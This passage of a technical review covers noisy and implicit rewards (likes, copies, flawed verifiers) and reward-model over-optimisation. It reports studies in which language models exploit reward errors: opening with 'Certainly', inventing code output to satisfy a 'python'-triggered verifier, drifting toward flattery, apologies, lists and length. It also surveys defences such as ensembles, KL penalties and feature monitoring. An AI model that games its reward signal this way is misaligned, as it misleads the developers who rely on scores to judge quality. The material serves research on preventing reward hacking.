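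The team proves that the resulting loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But the recorded copies show only how often the two conditions hold together, the product $qe$. A copy rate of 3.5% could mean that 70% of users are satisfied and 5% of those copy, or that 35% are satisfied and 10% of those copy. The two networks could swap roles without changing the combined loss. To separate quality from the habit of copying, a developer needs more information, such as a known copying propensity for some types of response.

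For their experiments, the researchers took datasets with explicit ratings and hid many of the positive labels. They measured $R^2$ against the original ratings.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback counts as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Plain inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
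| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer and made almost no difference on UltraFeedback. The team attributes this to plain weighting still counting missing feedback as a bad label. ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets. Its advantage carried over to policy training, where a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.926 on HarmBench with ImplicitRM's rewards and 0.838 when missing feedback counted as bad.

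These experiments posed an easier problem than learning from real likes. The team varied the share of good responses that got a reaction from 10% to 90%, whereas Meta's users give a heart to only about one message in 1,000. In the simulation, a response's chance of a reaction also depended on its true label, so the tests may not reproduce the contrast between factual answers and casual replies that motivated the method. ImplicitRM also assumes that every copy shows approval, although people may copy an answer to complain about it or check it elsewhere.

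### Errors that remain after correction

A propensity model can correct only for differences that the developer has recorded. In the earlier example, people who enjoy chatting cast most of the votes, so the warm comments got 64% although only 35% of users preferred them. If the developer could tell who enjoys chatting, weighting the votes would recover the 35%. But if the records contain only prompts and responses, every vote on a given pair of answers gets the same weight, and the result stays at 64%.

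Weighting also fails for responses that almost never receive feedback. Users of Meta's chatbots, for example, tended to ignore clarifying questions. If a satisfied user has one chance in 100,000 of liking such a question, 50,000 good clarifying questions have a 61% chance of producing no likes. The developer would then estimate that none of them was good. If one question did get a like, that like would count 100,000 times, and the developer would estimate twice as many good questions as there were. The only solution is to collect new data on these responses, for example by asking users directly or paying annotators.

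Even a perfect correction for missing votes recovers only the result we would see if everyone voted. If 60% of all users prefer a flattering answer when they first read it, the corrected figure is 60%, even if most of them would reject it after checking its advice. A clean set can correct this if its labelers test the advice or check the facts. If the developer instead builds the clean set by asking more people which answer they like, CleanRM will adjust the other labels to match that preference for flattery.

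## Can reinforcement learning succeed when rewards are often wrong?

Reinforcement learning can work even when many rewards are wrong, provided the errors are random, because a policy learns from the average of many rewards. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program called a verifier, which checks the final answer or runs tests on the code and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Because researchers know the right answers, they can add errors to the rewards on purpose and still measure what the model learns.

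Verifiers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, one rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

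### Why random errors preserve the direction of learning

Let $r^*$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the policy receives. The false-positive rate $a$ is the chance that a wrong response gets a 1, and the false-negative rate $b$ is the chance that a correct response gets a 0. A wrong response then earns $a$ on average and a correct one earns $1-b$, so

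$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*.$$

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the average policy gradient, because training can't raise the probability of every response at once. The $a$ therefore drops out, and the average gradient is the true gradient multiplied by $J = 1-a-b$. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.3$, it points in the right direction but is 60% of its normal size. If $J=0$, the reward carries no information, and if $J$ is negative, it trains the model towards wrong answers.

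A developer who knows both rates can solve the equation for the true reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}.$$

With the same rates, an observed 1 becomes 1.5 and an observed 0 becomes −0.17. CleanRM converts labels with the same formula, and its converted values also average to the true labels, 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. Robust DPO applies the same idea to pairs.

The correction magnifies the errors along with the signal. If half of the responses are correct, the true reward has a variance of 0.25 and the corrected reward has a variance of 0.67. With $a=0.4$ and $b=0.5$, the corrected rewards are 6 and −4, and the variance is about 25. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, without adding information about which ones are wrong. In plain policy-gradient training without a KL penalty, this has the same average effect as a higher learning rate.

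With a KL penalty, the scale of the reward also affects the final policy. Suppose the starting model answers correctly half the time and $\beta=0.25$. By the formula for the best policy in the first section, training on true rewards leads to 98% correct answers, but with $J=0.6$ it leads to only 92%. Longer training won't close that gap, but correcting the rewards or lowering $\beta$ to 0.15 will.

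Two theoretical results appear to conflict because only one includes a KL penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that without the penalty, noise with a positive $J$ slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) includes the penalty and proves that the policy settles at a lower accuracy.

The theory of wrong rewards is older than its use with language models. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, described random errors with a confusion matrix, which lists the chance of each observed reward for each true one. With two possible rewards, its determinant is

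$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1-a & a\\ b & 1-b\end{pmatrix} = (1-a)(1-b)-ab = 1-a-b,$$

which is $J$ again. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had earlier studied errors that depend on the situation an agent is in, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. As Gupta and Joshi summarise the result, a few situations with corrupted rewards can be enough to make the agent perform almost as badly as possible.

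### What group normalisation changes

Many reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The training signal for response $i$, its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group. This normalisation cancels the correction. If two of four responses have an observed reward of 1, their advantages are +1 and those of the other two are −1, whether the developer writes the rewards as 1 and 0 or as 1.5 and −0.17.

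Normalisation also makes the loss of signal depend on the prompt's difficulty. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.3$, this gap is 61% of its noise-free size on a prompt the model solves half the time, but only 13% on one it solves 99% of the time. A rare mistake on such an easy prompt would stand out without noise, but with these error rates most of the zero rewards on that prompt are false negatives.

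El Mansouri and colleagues keep the corrected rewards but divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. They also test a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, so that the correction survives as a change of scale. They trained small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and flipped some of the rewards:

| Model | $a$, $b$ | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
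|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

In one case, the corrected run beat training on error-free rewards. The team suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation. Since the correction only enlarges the rewards here, another possibility is that the original KL penalty was too strong for this model.

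The team then replaced the artificial flips with real reward models and estimated their error rates on a fifth of the training data. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. A comparison under ordinary GRPO is a reason for caution about gains of this size. Correcting the rewards there without changing the normalisation should have no effect, because the advantages stay the same. However, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The researchers take the fall as evidence that the normalisation needs correcting too, but their theory implies that it is more likely to be variation between runs. The full correction gained less than 3 points with either reward model, which is smaller than that 3.7-point fall.

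### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems.

| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
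| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction of learning, including the collapse when $J$ was just below zero. The experiment was too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts the opposite result, with faster learning when there are no false negatives. The model's low starting accuracy explains the result better. When most responses are wrong, false positives affect most of the group and increase the spread of the rewards. For a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, with eight responses per group as in the experiment, the expected gap in advantage is about 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives.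 The ranking could therefore change for a model that is usually right. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 25 combinations of error rates on programming tasks and warns that its results don't establish a general preference for one kind of error.

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning can tolerate wrong rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and flipped the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that every correct response to those questions got 0 and every wrong one got 1. With 40% of questions flipped, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise, and according to Gupta and Joshi it collapsed at 30%, where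 $J$ is still 0.4.

In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using 40 phrases common in careful reasoning, such as "first I need to". The model reached 70.2%, close to the earlier 72%, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Most of the improvement on this test evidently didn't require rewarding correct answers. They conclude that the model had learned to reason in pretraining and that reinforcement learning only brought this ability out.

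In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipping the rewards for every response in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of single responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. This is the reverse of what Lv and colleagues expected. They flipped whole questions because they thought flipping single responses would do little more than slow training. Group normalisation may explain the result. If all eight responses to a prompt are correct, flipping the whole group gives eight zeros and no training signal, but flipping one response gives it a strongly negative advantage.

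### Gains from meaningless rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) went further and assigned rewards at random. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME, a newer mathematics competition.

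Random rewards have $J=0$, so they can't teach a model which answers are right. One explanation for the gains is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Performance rose steadily only with correct rewards, was unstable with random or incorrect ones, and collapsed with inverted ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training on incorrect rewards seemed to activate memorised answers in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo.

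Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues think that clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy, strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) counters that this effect is too small to explain the gains and that models outside the Qwen family can gain too. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random rewards improved both Qwen and Llama models on some logic tasks that already suited them, but didn't improve Llama on mathematics. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same responses and random rewards, and the outcomes still differed. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the model has already learned, and a higher score after training on bad rewards doesn't show that the model learned from them.

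### Errors that depend on the answer

A wrong answer key differs from a randomly flipped reward because it rewards the same wrong answer every time. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that this matters only if the model can produce that answer. If it can't, every response gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The most harmful keys are those that match mistakes the model already makes.

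Zhu and Kang studied such keys in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and dispute the earlier claims that training tolerates wrong answers. Shao and colleagues had also trained on answers that were supposedly all wrong and reported results close to those with correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked that dataset with stronger language models and by hand, and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. When they removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct answers, and no better than when they rewarded any response that put its answer in a box. When half of the answers were wrong, several methods meant to handle noise, including a correction like the one derived above, improved little on ordinary GRPO.

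They found that human errors did similar harm. In a sample of 600 questions that a model had to turn into database queries, 62% had faulty annotations. Models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on a corrected version.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with the model's own most common mistake, but found that Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science. On graph problems, Qwen and Llama both got worse with 50% wrong answers. The paper disagrees with Zhu and Kang partly over what counts as tolerance. In Zhu and Kang's tests, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. A loss of a few points can look small or serious, depending on how much the model gained overall.

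*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested reward errors that a model can learn to trigger. OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B were trained on arithmetic, where correct rewards raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Random noise only delayed learning. A verifier that rejected correct answers in a common format also only delayed it, because the models learned to use another format.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, and its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When the verifier instead accepted any response containing "python", the model began writing code and making up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The damage was greater with "python" because this behaviour replaced the model's ordinary reasoning, whereas opening with "Certainly" did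 not.

The initial error rate poorly predicted how much the errors would harm training. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the true one. Accepting them only above or only below the true answer caused fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The table compares the designs. Results are accuracy or changes in accuracy unless it states otherwise.

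| Study | Errors in the reward | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All rewards flipped on 40% of questions | Mathematics | 72.0%, against 75.9% without errors |
| Rad and colleagues | Single rewards flipped at random, $J=0.3$ | Programming | 14.6% to 16.0%, against 20.8% |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | 10% of single rewards flipped | Programming | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |
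| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | The model's commonest mistake used as the answer | Mathematics, science, graphs | Tolerance up to 70% or below 50%, depending on model and task |
| Zhu and Kang | The model's mistakes used as answers, after checking | Mathematics | 1.5 to 9.8 points lower |
| Egashira and colleagues | Wrong answers accepted if they contain a chosen word | Arithmetic | 64.3% or 0.6%, against 85.6% |

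### From mathematics to likes

Likes resemble the last row of the table more than the first. When error rates depend on the response, the false-positive rate $a$ no longer drops out of the gradient. In the cover-letter example, $J$ is positive for both answers, but the warm one gets more likes, so training on likes favours it.

Even if users' errors were random, the errors in the policy's rewards might not be. Rad and colleagues flipped each reward independently, so a wrong response that got a 1 by chance could get a 0 at the next attempt. But developers usually train a policy on a reward model's predictions of likes, and a reward model that overrates a response does so every time. It probably overrates similar responses too. Random errors in the labels can therefore become consistent errors in the reward, which the policy can learn to exploit.

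Likes are also a far weaker signal than the rewards in most of these experiments. If one satisfied user in 100 taps the like button and one dissatisfied user in 1,000 does, $J$ is 0.009. The corrected reward is then 111 for a like and −0.11 for its absence, so a few likes can dominate a batch of training data.

In an experiment closer to this situation, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended requests with three reward models, which agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 requests, and human evaluators broadly agreed with its judgments. The policy trained with the 85% model won only 4 percentage points more comparisons than it lost against the policy trained with the 75% model. Against the policy trained with the 65% model, the margin was 25 points. The errors came from real reward models, so they probably weren't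 purely random. But the least accurate model's scores also varied less, which may have weakened training on its own.

Reasoning models may tolerate noisy rewards partly because pretraining has already taught them to solve many of the problems, so almost any reward for careful work brings this ability out. But a pretrained model can write flattering comments on a cover letter as easily as candid ones, and a reward that favours flattery will bring out the flattering ones.

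Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that the harm from likes depends on whether flattery replaces good advice. Warm words before sound advice would be like "Certainly", while praise in place of advice would be like "python". As a remedy, they tested replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier in one step out of ten restored most of the learning in the milder cases, but preventing collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A developer who alternated likes with expert judgments might likewise get better advice that still came with flattery, unless the experts penalized the flattery.

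## How do models exploit the errors of a reward model, and what limits this?

A language model can exploit a reward model's errors without recognising them, because training and selection favour high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder a developer pushes for high scores, the more overrating contributes to the top responses' scores. Researchers call it over-optimisation when true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Most defences work well against random errors but poorly against errors shared by all the training labels.

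### The best of sixteen responses

Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is this quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 16 responses therefore scores about $1.77\times1.41=2.5$. If we measure quality and scores from their averages, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

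$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s] = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})} = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The chosen response thus has a true quality of about 1.25, which is half its score, and the rest is error. A perfect reward model would have chosen a response with a quality of 1.77. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that if all errors were of this kind, true quality would always rise with the score.

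Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, can make a response score highest because of an error rather than its quality. For example, a reward model might score 99% of responses perfectly but give the rest a huge bonus for some glitch unrelated to quality. If the bonuses vary enough in size, the response with the largest bonus always gets the highest score.

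| Responses to choose from | Normal errors: score | Normal errors: quality | Rare huge errors: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With 16 responses, the rare errors do less harm than the normal ones, because 85% of samples of that size contain no glitch. With 1,000, nearly every sample contains one, and the top-scoring response is no better than one picked at random. A developer who tests only small samples could easily miss the problem.

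Errors can also depend on a feature the model can produce, such as flattery. Let the score be $c+f$, where $c$ is the soundness of the advice and $f$ is the amount of flattery. The two are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses again scores 2.5, because its advice is 1.25 units sounder than average and it has 1.25 units more flattery. If each unit of flattery reduces true quality by $h$, the chosen response is $1.25\,(1-h)$ units better than average. With $h=1$, it is no better than average. With $h=1.5$, it is 0.62 units worse than average, or 1.15 units worse if chosen from 1,000 responses.

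Training can make a rare feature common, whereas best-of-N can pick only from what the model already writes. Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses contain a stock phrase that the reward model overscores by two points. By the formula for the best policy, the phrase appears in 7% of responses after training with $\beta=1$ and in 97% with $\beta=0.25$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss from errors depends in general on the exponential of the error divided by $\beta$. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

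### The curves of 2022 and what came later

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation without paying for huge numbers of human judgments by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true ones. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. When they optimised a policy against a small model, the scores from both models rose at first, but then the large model's score fell while the small model's kept rising.

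With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the following formulas fitted the true score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constant $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ how quickly errors reduce it. Their values differ by method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers calculate the KL divergence for best-of-N as $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. They chose the best-of-N formula using results up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$.

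Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Training on four times as many comparisons also helped substantially, but four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

These experiments leave out the main problem with likes, which is that they may not reflect good advice. The labels contained no noise, and the large model's judgments were correct by definition. A similar curve for a reward model trained on likes would show where higher predictions stop bringing more real likes, but the likes might have stopped reflecting good advice long before that point.

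Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clear rule for how $a$ and $b$ depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues later derived a limit on the gain in true quality from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma_q\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model can help while $K$ is the smaller term. Once the data term is smaller, moving further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With $p=1$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the justified budget by about 4.6 and the limit on quality by roughly a quarter.

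Nobody knows $p$ for a real chatbot, so the formula can help adjust a budget that already works but can't supply the first one. The evidence for its exact form is also limited. A plain logarithm of $M$ fitted the results almost as well as its square root ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest model), and the experiments reweighted or selected existing responses without training a policy.

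KL budgets also don't transfer well between methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later calculated the highest score that any method could reach at each KL divergence. On summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-N came close to this maximum, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. A KL budget that is safe for PPO could therefore allow best-of-N to over-optimise. They compared scores from the reward model itself, so their results don't show that best-of-N gives better responses.

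### KL penalties and early stopping

In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. The true score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this may depend on training settings. With either method, the developer has to decide how far to optimize and can't tell from the reward model's rising score when true quality has peaked.

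Heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty altogether, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their argument relies on making extremely overrated responses slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a false bonus larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that a bonus above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only about

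$$0.01\times\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} \approx 0.16.$$

For bonuses above 100,000, a probability of 0.01% gives the same gain in reward, and the KL divergence drops to about 0.0025. The policy can therefore get a very high average reward while 99.99% of its responses stay the same. This doesn't work under a normal distribution, because extreme values are so rare that making them more common requires more and more KL divergence.

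Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring text found unusual strings, but the starting model was extremely unlikely to write them. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added only about 0.02 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 13.

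But light tails alone don't prevent over-optimisation. In the flattery example, every quantity is normally distributed, yet quality falls when $h$ exceeds 1 because the error depends on something that also lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the falling curves of 2022.

Capping the reward would limit how much a policy can gain from rare glitches in the reward model. If the reward is the predicted probability of a like, it can't exceed 1, so a glitch in 1% of responses can add at most 0.01 to the average. The logit of that probability has no upper limit, so using it as the reward would remove this protection. But a cap doesn't stop the policy from gaining reward by adding flattery to every response, and it can hide real differences between very good responses.

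### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models so that one model's mistake counts for less. Take the best-of-16 example again, with an error variance of 1, and suppose all members share a fraction $s$ of that variance. Averaging $k$ members leaves an error variance of $s+(1-s)/k$. The chosen response then has the following quality:

| Shared part of the error | One model | Five models | Unlimited models |
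|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Half | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| All | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this for trained policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that training on the members' long-run average score would produce, so any bias in that average remains.

Instead of averaging, a developer can be more cautious and use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

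$$r(x,y) = \operatorname{mean}_i r_i(x,y) - \lambda\,\operatorname{Var}_i r_i(x,y).$$

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both cautious methods with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and again treated a larger model's scores as the truth. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, plain averaging led to over-optimisation but the cautious methods did not. All three methods improved the final true score by about 75% over a single reward model, compared with about 30% when the labels were clean. With PPO, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to avoid over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

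Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is a useful warning only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five reward models all give a flattering answer a score of 2, and give a sound but unusual answer 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The sound answer has the higher average, 2.4. With $\lambda=0.5$, the penalty lowers its score to 1.88 and leaves the flattering answer at 2, so the worse answer ranks higher.

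Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared errors of this kind in ensembles trained on human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and turned each into five reward models. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two from different pretrained models disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. This diversity made ensembles more effective in best-of-N summarisation, as responses chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five reward models from the same pretraining and 90% for five with separate pretraining.

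Models trained with reinforcement learning still exploited features that every reward model in the ensemble overrated. About 8% of assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, compared with about 50% after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the team rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

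Training an ensemble of many large models is expensive, so developers often use cheaper designs. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, such as adding multiple output layers to one shared network, training a small set of extra weights for each member, or averaging the members' weights. Sharing most of the network saves money, but it probably also increases the proportion of errors that members have in common.

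### Bayesian non-negative reward modelling

Another approach tries to make a single reward model less dependent on superficial features. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as a sum over $K$ factors:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k,\Phi_k\ge 0.$$

$\theta_k$ measures how strongly a response shows factor $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is the factor's weight across the whole dataset. The method, BNRM, treats both as uncertain and initially assumes that most are close to zero. Training balances the usual Bradley–Terry fit against a penalty for departing from that assumption. A factor keeps a substantial weight only if it helps to predict enough labels, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual labelling mistakes. Factors also can't be negative, so they can't cancel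 one another, which makes them easier to interpret.

Duan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 comparisons and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. With 40% flipped, BNRM improved accuracy by up to 16.7% over an ordinary reward model, and did about as well as an ordinary one trained with 10% to 20% flipped. On a hard section of the RM-Bench test, in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, BNRM also reduced the correlation between score and response length from 0.488 to 0.123.

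BNRM's accuracy on that section is less impressive. The ordinary model chose the right response in 33.6% of the hard pairs, and BNRM's overall average and results on the easier sections imply that it did so in about 36%. Guessing would give 50%. BNRM therefore still scored the longer, better-formatted wrong answer higher in almost two-thirds of these pairs. The assumption that few factors matter doesn't remove a bias that predicts many labels, and a bias toward flattery could easily be one of the factors that keep a large weight.

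Duan and colleagues also used BNRM to train two Llama-based policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks. Their table reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points over the starting models, but the individual scores give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Most of the larger gain comes from a single trivia test. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two experts preferred the trained model's answer 51% of the time on average and the starting model's 31%. This suggests that training helped, but it doesn't show how much BNRM contributed, because the experts didn't see answers from a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

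### Monitoring length, emoji and stock phrases

The features that Eisenstein and colleagues found are easy to measure. A developer can generate responses to a fixed set of prompts throughout training and track their average length and how often they contain lists, emoji and common phrases. At Meta, "bye" turned out to be one of the words worth tracking. If 8% of responses contained a list at the start, a developer comparing samples of 1,000 responses would reliably detect a rise to 12%, long before the share reached 50%.

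Developers can monitor only the features they think to count, and a change in one, such as more frequent lists, isn't always harmful, since some questions call for a list. Penalising one feature may also lead the policy to exploit another. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* looks for broader warning signs in the policy's internal activations, which differed clearly between over-optimised and normal responses. Its method gives this information to the reward model and updates that model during training, but someone still has to decide which responses count as over-optimised.

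A second reward model can also serve as a monitor, but it needs to be independent of the first. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data and with a general language model not trained on them. The general model detected more reward hacking.

### Weighted sums and constraints

Developers often combine several rewards, such as likes with weight $w$ and helpfulness with weight $1-w$. Suppose flattery raises an answer's like score by 3 and lowers its helpfulness score by 1. Flattery then raises the total reward when $3w>1-w$, or $w>0.25$. Without a KL penalty, the best policy never flatters at $w=0.24$ and always flatters at $w=0.26$. Developers can't easily find this threshold in advance, because it depends on which kinds of flattery the policy learns to produce.

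A constraint sets the acceptable loss directly. The developer might maximise likes on condition that average helpfulness falls by no more than 0.1, which in this example limits flattery to one answer in ten. If $H$ is the current average helpfulness and $H_{\min}$ the lowest acceptable level, training maximises the like score plus $\lambda H$ and regularly updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(H_{\min}-H)\}.$$

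The weight $\lambda$ rises when helpfulness is too low and falls when helpfulness is more than high enough. The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly it changes. *IR$^3$* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, also with a changing weight, that splits the reward into a clean part and a part linked to hacking, then caps the second part.

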